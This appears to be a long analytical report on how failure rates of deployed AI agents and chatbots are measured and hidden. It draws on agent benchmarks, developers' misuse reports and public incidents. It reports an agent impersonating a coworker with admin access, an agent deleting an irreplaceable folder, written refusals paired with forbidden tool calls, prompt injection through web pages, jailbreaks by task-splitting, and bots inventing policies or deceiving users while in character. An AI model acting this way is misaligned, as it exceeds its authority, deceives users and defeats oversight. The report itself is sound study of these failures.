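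Mistakes in real runs come in clusters. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs, mostly programming and computer-use tasks. In the programming runs, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, and 40.4% after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

When mistakes cluster, the same number of them falls in fewer runs. If the chance of a mistake depended only on the previous step, the programming figures would imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. At that rate, 77% of 30-step runs would contain at least one mistake if mistakes were independent, but only about 60% would with the clustering. The affected runs would contain more mistakes each, which may make them harder to rescue.

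Models can also complete long tasks more often than their success rates on single jobs would predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on repairing and completing calls to simulated online services. Models passed 92.9% of the single jobs. The product of their single-job rates predicted that they would pass 41.4% of chains of 20 jobs, but they passed 74.4%. Both chain figures exclude two groups of tasks that no model completed at that length. Including them lowers the actual pass rate to 60.9%.

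Wan and colleagues at Postman, which sells software for building and testing APIs, offer two explanations for the 33-point gap. The grader checked only the final result of a chain of steps and the earlier results it depended on, so it did not count some mistakes along the way. Also, a model that copes with the start of a job tends to cope with the rest. They did not measure how much each contributes, so the gap can't be used to correct the formula for another product. The chain would learn more by counting spoiled batches directly.

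### Checks, retries and human approval

Wang and colleagues use a simple model with illustrative numbers to show how much recovery matters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about 60% survive.

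Recovery seems to depend heavily on the feedback an agent gets from its environment. In Rahman and colleagues' programming runs, the agents failed to catch the first mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but they still solved the task 72% of the time because a failing test exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. The pharmacy chain's record system might help its assistant recover by rejecting a dose that doesn't exist, but it would accept a plausible dose for the wrong patient.

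Agents can encounter evidence of a mistake and still not act on it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude annotated the runs. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how often such evidence helps agents recover and complete a task.

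Retries can help if failures are partly random. If one attempt at the chain's 200-step batch fails 18% of the time, two independent attempts would both fail about 3% of the time. Wan and colleagues had each model try each task five times. Depending on the model, at least one attempt succeeded on 85% to 92% of tasks, but all five succeeded on only 42% to 86%. An operator benefits from retries only if it can identify a successful attempt and the failed ones have no lasting effects.

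That second condition is hard to meet when the tool orders medicine. Conventional software prevents duplicate orders by giving each request a key, so that the ordering system ignores a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes a new request on every attempt, which may not match the old key. If it doesn't match, the branch could receive two orders.

Human approval reduces the failure rate per step, p, by the share of mistakes the reviewer catches. If a pharmacist approved every step and caught three-quarters of the wrong ones, p would fall from 0.1% to 0.025% and the batch's failure rate from 18% to about 5%. This assumes the pharmacist stays as alert at step 200 as at step 1, which is unlikely. The chain could ask for approval only when the assistant changes a record, but then nobody would check its messages to the branches.

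An agent also has to know when to ask, as OpenAI's difficult office tasks showed.

### Failures that need tools

An agent can take an action that nobody authorised without writing anything that looks harmful. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different coworker and waited 81 turns for an answer. A filter for dangerous text would probably have found nothing.

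A model with tools can take actions that can't be undone. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, none necessary for the task and 75% irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The grader scored the run as solved. The count of 65 is approximate, because a keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions and the two AI judges that reviewed the runs often disagreed about what was unsafe.

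An operator can save copies of an agent's state and restore an earlier one, but restoring it doesn't recall a message the agent has sent or cancel an order it has placed. In Wang and colleagues' sample, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough to recover in 35 of the 95 failed runs.

Agents also read material that strangers wrote. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes how text on a web page can redirect an agent by appearing to be a legitimate part of its task. A letter in the pharmacy chain's nightly batch could contain a line telling the assistant to change a delivery address. The employee who started the batch asked for nothing harmful, so testing whether the model refuses harmful requests would not cover this case.

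The operator's software can cause a failure by itself. Wang and colleagues searched 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the directing agent, and the surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had written. The user would see that answer even though the provider's logs would record a blocked reply.

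### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

*AgentHarm* (2024), an early benchmark of agents' willingness to do harm, gave models harmful tasks that needed several calls to simple simulated tools. It scored both whether the models refused and whether they could complete the task. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2% without any attempt to trick it. The survey also cites a test in which harmful requests to GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% when the model controlled a web browser.

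Newer models still refuse less often when they have tools, but the most carefully matched comparison found a much smaller difference. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests paired with images, such as a picture of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. Each model answered once without tools and once with tools for zooming, labeling objects, reading text and running code. Every model refused less often with the tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The table gives the results for five of the models.

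| Model | Failed to refuse, no tools | Failed to refuse, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

Using tools seems to affect the failure rate more than what the tools return. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate barely changed. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose, even on requests that the model had refused without tools. Repeating the user's original request just before the final answer cut the failure rate by 7.6% on average, which is consistent with Takehi and colleagues' suspicion that tool results bury the original request.

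All four tools helped the model examine an image, and none could order medicine or send a message. The 5.7 points therefore measure how using tools changes a model's answers, not how often a model takes harmful actions when its tools allow them.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested actions by giving five open-weight models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools such as one for retrieving a patient's record. When the models had tools, they made a forbidden tool call on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they refused in chat, depending on the model. Command R had the lowest rate. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

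Gupta and colleagues also reworded the requests, and only the versions for agents named specific tools, so the wording may explain some of the effect. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested the effect of wording separately on six commercial and open-weight models. Naming the tool instead of describing the goal made a significant difference for only one model, GPT-5.2. This makes wording a less likely explanation, though the two studies used different models and requests.

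Cartagena and Teixeira gave models requests designed to get around their safeguards, then compared what each model wrote with what it did in the same run. They did not run a chat-only version. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden tool call. An operator that checked only the text would have counted those runs as safe.

The results also show that a model can look safe because it does little. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, against 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs, which is of little use in a product that depends on them. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

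The operator's instructions also had a large effect. A prompt that told GPT-5.2 to check whether each action was authorised raised its share of runs without forbidden calls from 31% to 73%, and a prompt that encouraged tool use lowered it to 16%.

Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those calls. Attempts and harm therefore need separate counts. A developer that reads the requests can count the attempts, but only the operator is sure to know which ones its systems carried out. Cartagena wrote the blocking software, so he has an interest in the result on leaks, but not in the result on attempts.

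### The same model in different software

A harness is the software that builds an agent's requests, runs its tools and controls what it remembers. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, provides an unusually clean test of how much the harness matters. Human testers solved all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for the same model in two harnesses.

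In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, three of which appear below.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
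| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best from each harness and come from different effort levels. The gap is about 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort and 45 when both run at high. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

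Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for Sol in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

These scores measure capability, so they don't show whether a better harness makes an agent more or less likely to cause harm. An agent that forgets its earlier steps might order the same tablets twice, while one with a better memory might pursue an unauthorised plan for longer. But if the harness can change a score this much, an operator can't assume that a failure rate measured in the developer's harness applies to its own. The pharmacy chain makes a similar choice when it decides whether its software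 resends a whole night's history, shortens it, or relies on the developer's storage.

### What a published agent failure rate assumes

On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports results from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026.

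The 48% rate comes from tasks chosen to tempt the model, so it doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary work. OpenAI specifies that Sol ran "without production safeguards", but it is unclear from the sentence whether Astra did too. An operator would need to know this, and which safeguards come with the model through the API. How much the 0% shows depends on the number of runs. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a failure would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

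For more ordinary work, Astra's system card reports about 6 seriously unwanted actions per 10,000 simulated Codex tasks. If that rate held, an operator whose agent did 1,000 tasks a day could expect about four such actions a week.

The pharmacy chain has little reason to expect the same rate of 6 per 10,000 tasks, because that rate comes from OpenAI's internal programming work with simulated tool results. The chain's nightly assistant would work on medical records with different permissions, and without the tests that help a programming agent notice its mistakes. The chain's tasks may also be far longer or shorter than OpenAI's, which matters because the rate is per task.

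For an agent's failure rate to be usable in other products, the developer would have to publish the tools the agent had, what it could do without approval, the typical number of steps, the harness, and what happened after a failed attempt. Reporting attempted and completed actions separately would also help, because an operator with no software to block forbidden calls could then use the rate of attempts, which may be much higher than the rate of completed actions.

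## What do developers' reports on API misuse show, and what do they miss?

Developers' misuse reports describe in detail how some customers have used a model to harm people, and roughly how the developer caught them. They can't show how common misuse is, because they leave out the cases the developer missed and the total amount of use. They also contain very little about honest operators, such as the pharmacy chain, whose products fail.

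Three companies publish such reports regularly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, weapons work, risky biological research and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into rival models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, has eight case studies, most about scams and covert influence campaigns. The cases involved both ChatGPT and API access, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026).

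The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has a wider range of evidence. It draws on use of Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for the victims. Google can therefore learn of an attack from the victim, even if the attacker never used Gemini.

### How developers find a case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. Investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts. They use what they learn to improve the automated checks.

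The September cases show some of the leads that investigators follow. Sometimes a classifier blocks a request and a person looks into it. Other leads are details of the account, such as a disposable email address, a virtual payment card or a connection that hides the customer's location. One suspicious account can also lead to others that share its infrastructure. For example, Anthropic traced the logins of one Claude reseller to proxies (computers that relay traffic for others) that a network of banned accounts had also used.

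Outsiders sometimes notice misuse that the developer has missed. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence campaigns in the September report from tips. One came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and the other from OpenAI, which had seen someone return to its own platform. Anthropic found the other seven itself.

Companies also use their models to search the evidence. Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI calling AI "a force multiplier for our expert investigative teams".

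An AI developer may see an influence campaign earlier than a social network does, because people plan and write the material with the model before they post it. But Anthropic can no longer see a campaign once it goes live, so it relies on public research and other companies' data to find out what happened next.

### An espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

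The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs, which looked like routine security work on their own, and assigned them to several copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using a weakness Claude had found. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

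Anthropic could see what the attackers sent to Claude, what Claude did and how quickly the requests arrived, which at peak was several per second. From this it inferred that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it does not explain how it measured that work. Its records would also miss anything the attackers did without Claude. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. If they did much of this checking outside Claude, the human share was larger than the 10 to 20% Anthropic estimated.

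Anthropic also concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but did not publish its evidence. Because Anthropic can see only how Claude is used, its view that the case probably reflects how people use other companies' leading models is a guess, though a plausible one.

Outsiders could check very little of this because the report names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could look for. That is a good reason to be cautious about the details, although the victims and authorities that Anthropic notified may know more. A later Anthropic analysis gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 and added some technical detail, but it is not independent confirmation.

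The September 2026 report is easier to check because it lists web domains, network addresses or social media accounts for many cases, and some of its findings match what others had published. For example, Microsoft had already described the method a Russian group used to attack hotel guests through the wifi. Such matches support the claim that an operation existed, but they don't show how much Claude contributed to it.

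### Dating apps full of chatbots

GTG-15001 is more like the operators in the earlier sections, because it built a consumer product on a developer's model. According to Anthropic, this Chinese studio used Claude to write more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Users paid to send more messages. The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three invented ones, to make video calls that would convince users the apps were genuine.

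Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented people, at least 25,000 users and about 2.36 million messages from Claude. That is an average of at most about 94 messages per user.

Anthropic could read the system prompt and a sample of the conversations. The prompt instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated, but otherwise it read like the prompt for an ordinary role-play or companion app. No single exchange showed how the studio made money or what it had promised users. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the sampled exchanges. In a few, including some where users disclosed a serious illness, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in character.

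A grader that read only these conversations could easily have concluded that the product was working as intended. Anthropic also had the studio's developer documentation, which showed that the apps changed their behaviour while app stores were reviewing them. Anthropic does not explain how it got this documentation, but it likely came from the studio's use of Claude to write the apps. If the studio had written the apps with another company's model, Anthropic might have seen only the chats.

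Outsiders can look up the apps and domains Anthropic listed, and Apple and Google received further details. Only Anthropic can verify the numbers of messages and invented people. Anthropic does not estimate how many users lost money.

### A platform that came back

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that might make it spread more easily. Such work can help develop vaccines, but the application named a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

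Investigators found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. They could not read the scientists' questions because the platform sent them through a service with zero data retention. But the platform's developers also used Claude to build it, through accounts without that protection, and investigators learned about the business from those accounts.

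Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through partners that retained no data. The developers then changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described the problem as needless refusals.

If Anthropic had judged the ban by the number of blocked requests from this platform, the new software would have made the ban look successful. But the scientists could have been asking the same questions and getting answers from another company's model.

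Outsiders can check little about this case because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it wanted to avoid exposing them to harm.

### Why a count of cases is not a rate

As with alerts, the number of reported cases depends partly on how much of the misuse the developer catches. If it catches 20 of 100 operations one year and 40 of 50 the next, its reported cases will double even though the number of operations halved.

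The largest published set of cases has this problem. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on how threatening the person appeared, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

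Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. Their data may be consistent with that, but a rising share of risky accounts in a selected sample can't establish it. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample doesn't represent even the accounts that Anthropic banned. This selection may also have raised the share of accounts that had used Claude Code (80%), since a long coding session probably leaves more detail than a few chat messages.

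The published case reports are even more selective. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report probably originated in China, but that doesn't mean 40% of misuse does, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and may be better at finding some kinds of operation than others.

Cases also vary widely in size. In the September report, one case covers a single subscriber who built a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, and another covers one person in Bangladesh with 29 accounts. A third, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, is a campaign to copy Claude's abilities that involved thousands of accounts and more than 151 million exchanges in three months.

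Adding up the companies' cases wouldn't give a total for the industry either, because the same operation could appear in several reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that this kind of activity is seldom limited to one platform. The dating studio, for example, used models from several companies.

Sometimes the records point to the wrong organisation. One activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and mixed the attack traffic with the customers' own. The customers' accounts would therefore appear to be the attackers. Customers can also blame the wrong company for a bad answer. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese competitor, secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. If so, they would have blamed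 Kimi for Claude's mistakes.

Outside tips could help estimate how much misuse a developer misses. If outsiders report 50 operations in a year and the developer has already found 30 of them, it would be catching about 60% of all operations, assuming the 50 are a fair sample. They probably wouldn't be, because outsiders mostly notice campaigns that have reached the public, but the estimate would still be better than none. Anthropic identifies the tips that led to cases, but doesn't say how many tips concerned operations it already knew about.

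The September report comes closest to a systematic count in its search of 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions". Anthropic found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The report does not give the number of accounts or requests searched, so even this count can't be turned into a rate.

### What the numbers of bans can show

Anthropic also publishes the total number of accounts it bans, which doesn't depend on which cases it considers notable. The table covers four half-years, with the latest figures taken from Anthropic's page on enforcement. Those for late 2025 come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that repeats the company's numbers. The rest come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and an earlier edition (2025). The last two columns are calculated from the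 others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, share of appeals | Overturned, share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

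Without the total number of accounts, these figures don't show what share of customers Anthropic bans. They cover every kind of breach, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and they don't separate API customers from people on Claude.ai. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts, far fewer than the 2.14 million that Anthropic banned in 2025.

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and it is unclear why. Between August 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic broadened its description of the breaches that can lead to a ban, but this can't explain the rise because the broader description already applied to the earlier period's 1.45 million bans. Networks that create fake accounts in bulk are a possible cause, since a single operation can account for thousands of bans.

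The appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans the wrong account. If its reviewers decided appeals correctly, at least 42,000 of the bans in early 2026, or 0.37%, were mistakes. If the people who didn't appeal would have won as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million, or 10.6%. The true figure is probably between the two, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. These estimates ignore the fact that some appeals relate to bans from an earlier period.

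That is an estimate of precision. The table doesn't measure recall, because it omits accounts that break the rules unnoticed. An overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* describes a combination of automated detection and user reports, but the figures are in separate templates.

### What an honest operator can learn

Misuse reports cover customers who mean harm or hide what they are doing, so the reports might never mention a well-meaning operator whose product often fails.

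The reports contain some evidence about the model's own failures. Anthropic says that Claude frequently overstated its findings in the espionage campaign and occasionally invented them, but it gives no rate for either. Invented findings would also be a problem for a security company doing authorised tests with similar software.

The reports include slightly more on refusals. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian group, but it was less consistent when the group split the work into smaller pieces over several sessions. If "nine out of ten" means ten requests, the true refusal rate for such requests could be from about 55% to almost 100%. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials, then produced similar material when they asked again.

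These examples come from people Anthropic had already caught, so they can't show how often refusals fail in general. They are more useful as ideas for tests. The pharmacy chain could check whether its assistant gives way when someone repeats a refused request or spreads it over several conversations. It would have to find its own examples of wrong refills.

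## How do failures in operators' products come to light?

In the best-documented cases, outsiders found the failures. A consumer group bought a toy, journalists questioned a city's chatbot, and customers compared emails from a support bot. None of these cases shows how often the product failed, and in two of them it is hard to tell which model was involved.

### A talking bear

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four toys with chatbots inside for its annual report on toy hazards, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Each toy cost less than $200. The group fully tested three of them, because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet.

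One of the toys tested was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though buyers could choose another model. Without involving any children, the testers asked each toy about dangerous household objects and adult topics, both at the start of a conversation and later in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

The other two toys deflected most of the questions, but Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. Early in a conversation, it usually said a little about adult topics and then changed the subject. In longer conversations, it discussed sex explicitly and brought up practices the testers had not mentioned. Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, rather than GPT-4o.

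Before PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025, OpenAI referred it to the company's usage policies, which require operators to keep minors safe, and said that it monitored its services for violations. According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), PIRG announced the next day that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy. OpenAI said in a short statement that it had done so because FoloToy violated its policies, but did not mention whether its own monitoring had flagged Kumma's conversations. Even if OpenAI had the text of those conversations, it would have needed some sign that a child might be speaking, such as a system prompt describing a toy.

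Futurism reported that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then paused sales of all its products for a safety audit. But when AFP checked the company's website, the bear was still for sale at the same price, now with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In December, the Ars Technica article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that PIRG had shown Kumma defining the word "kink" and explaining how to light a match. The article identifies the bear's model as GPT-4o mini, but PIRG's report named GPT-4o.

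Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that by March 2026 FoloToy was advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1, although OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests that the advertising may be false, or that FoloToy may have opened an account under another name or be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It could also be buying access from an unofficial reseller.

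PIRG also tested how much developers ask of new customers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. On three of the platforms, PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes each time. A developer may therefore not know that a customer makes toys until an outsider points it out.

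NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG found more than two dozen toys advertised online as running on leading models. Sellers of at least five said the toys used Google's Gemini, which Google does not allow in products for minors. Model developers may have trouble checking sellers' claims. In December OpenAI was still investigating whether the toymaker Alilo was sending traffic through its API.

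In March 2026, two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mattel and other toy companies, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026).

### A city's advice to businesses

In October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, announced MyCity, a chatbot that would help business owners deal with the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, according to *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, HackerNoon's copy of an article by the news outlet The Markup. Azure offers models from several companies, so this doesn't show which developer's model the chatbot used.

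About five months later, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) revealed that the bot was telling employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could reject tenants because of their source of income. Quartz compared one of the answers with the city's own website. The bot had said landlords need not accept tenants on rental assistance, but the city has prohibited such discrimination since 2008, with some exceptions.

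The city had warned visitors that the bot might produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. After the article appeared, Adams admitted that the bot was "wrong in some areas" but argued that a new technology has to be tried in the real world, according to TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law*. The city left the bot online, according to Offenhartz's Associated Press report, *AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city also added a stronger warning telling visitors to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice", quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

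A warning like this may reduce the harm from wrong answers, but it doesn't make them less common. It also meant that the city was offering business owners a guide to its rules that they were not supposed to rely on.

In January 2026, 22 months after the first article, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut the bot down. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he called it unusable and expected the closure to help fill a budget gap.

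### An invented login policy

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a programming assistant made by Anysphere, found that signing in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed customer support, and a bot named "Sam" soon replied that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a security feature, though no such policy existed.

The user did not suspect either, according to CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article. After the user posted about the logouts on Reddit, other programmers took Sam's reply as official confirmation of a new policy, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

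Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, said on Reddit that a support bot had given an incorrect answer and that the company was looking for a bug that was logging users out. Anysphere later fixed the bug, which affected people on slow connections, and offered refunds. It also began labeling support replies written by AI, according to Particle's *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*.

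The invented policy was convincing because it explained something that had really happened. Customers could compare their emails, but only Anysphere could confirm that the policy was false. Another customer told Goldman (2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*) that she had received the same reply several times and that it was probably written by AI. Sam may therefore have repeated the mistake, but only Anysphere could count these replies and the total number of emails Sam answered.

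### What each kind of finder can see

Consumer groups can show whether a failure is avoidable by putting the same questions to competing products. Two of the three toys PIRG tested refused to discuss topics that the third, Kumma, discussed at length. Common Sense Media tested Miko 3, which PIRG had also tested, and two other toys, and judged in *AI Toys* that AI toys pose unacceptable risks for young children. But such groups can test only a few products, and they tend to choose well-known ones.

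Journalists can find wrong answers when they have a reliable source to check them against, as The Markup did with city law, but they can't make an operator act on their findings.

Customers see far more of a product's ordinary use than any tester does, but they often can't tell when an answer is wrong. Other people, such as a child's parents, may not see the conversation at all. Curio, another toymaker in PIRG's report, gives parents full transcripts, but FoloToy gave them no record of Kumma's conversations, so they would have had to overhear the toy. Reports to parents may also be inaccurate. Miko 3's report showed 19 minutes of use in a week when PIRG's testers had used the toy for more than an hour.

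Academic researchers are more likely to report how many times they tried. The study of health disinformation described earlier reported 30 attempts per chatbot, so readers can estimate how often those particular requests succeeded.

Legal claims bring some failures to light, but each ruling covers only one dispute. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. Most people who lose a small sum to a wrong answer probably never make a claim.

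People can only find failures in products they have access to. Anyone could buy Kumma or question MyCity, but only patients could use the pharmacy chain's refill assistant, and only the chain's staff could see what its nightly assistant did to the records. An employee who noticed a wrong dose might tell a manager, but would have little reason to tell a journalist. The public cases therefore overrepresent products that anyone can use and mistakes that a reader can recognise in the text.

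### What a handful of trials can prove

A single bad answer proves that a product can fail. Several in a row show that a failure is easy to produce. If the true failure rate for a question is p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials fail is p^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the lowest rate that is still plausible:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For three failures in three trials, the lower limit on the failure rate is about 37%. The table gives the limits for several results. Each limit holds separately with 95% confidence.

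| Result | Lowest plausible failure rate | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1 trial | 5% | 100% |
| 3 failures in 3 trials | 37% | 100% |
| 10 failures in 10 trials | 74% | 100% |
| 1 failure in 20 trials | 0.3% | 22% |
| No failures in 5 trials | 0% | 45% |

These limits apply only if the tester fixes the number of trials beforehand and reports them all. A tester who asks 50 questions and publishes only the three worst answers has shown much less than the second row indicates. Murray and colleagues do not give the number of trials, and describe the answers they publish as "simply a sample". They also note that the toys did not always answer the same question in the same way.

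How often users encounter a failure depends on both how often the model fails on a question and how often the question comes up. Suppose Kumma fails half the time when a conversation turns to sex. If one in 10,000 conversations takes that turn, the failure rate is 0.5 per 10,000 conversations, but it rises to 50 per 10,000 if one in 100 does. Testers can measure how Kumma handles the topic by running more trials, but they need a sample of real conversations to learn how often the topic comes up. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask about sex in the way their testers did. Questions about matches seem more likely to come up.

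A few wrong answers are more informative about MyCity, because the city built it to answer the kinds of questions landlords and employers would naturally ask about tenants and tips. But The Markup's journalists chose what to ask, so they may have received a higher share of wrong answers than business owners did.

For some products, the failure rate hardly matters. One sexually explicit conversation is enough reason to take a toy away from small children, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of Kumma, without publishing any estimate of how often the toy failed.

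Numbers matter more for judging a repair. If PIRG asked a repaired Kumma five questions and got five good answers, the bear could still fail on up to 45% of such questions. FoloToy has also changed models or advertised different ones since the first test, so a clean result might reflect a new model instead of better safeguards, and the next change of model could undo the improvement.

### Public incident databases

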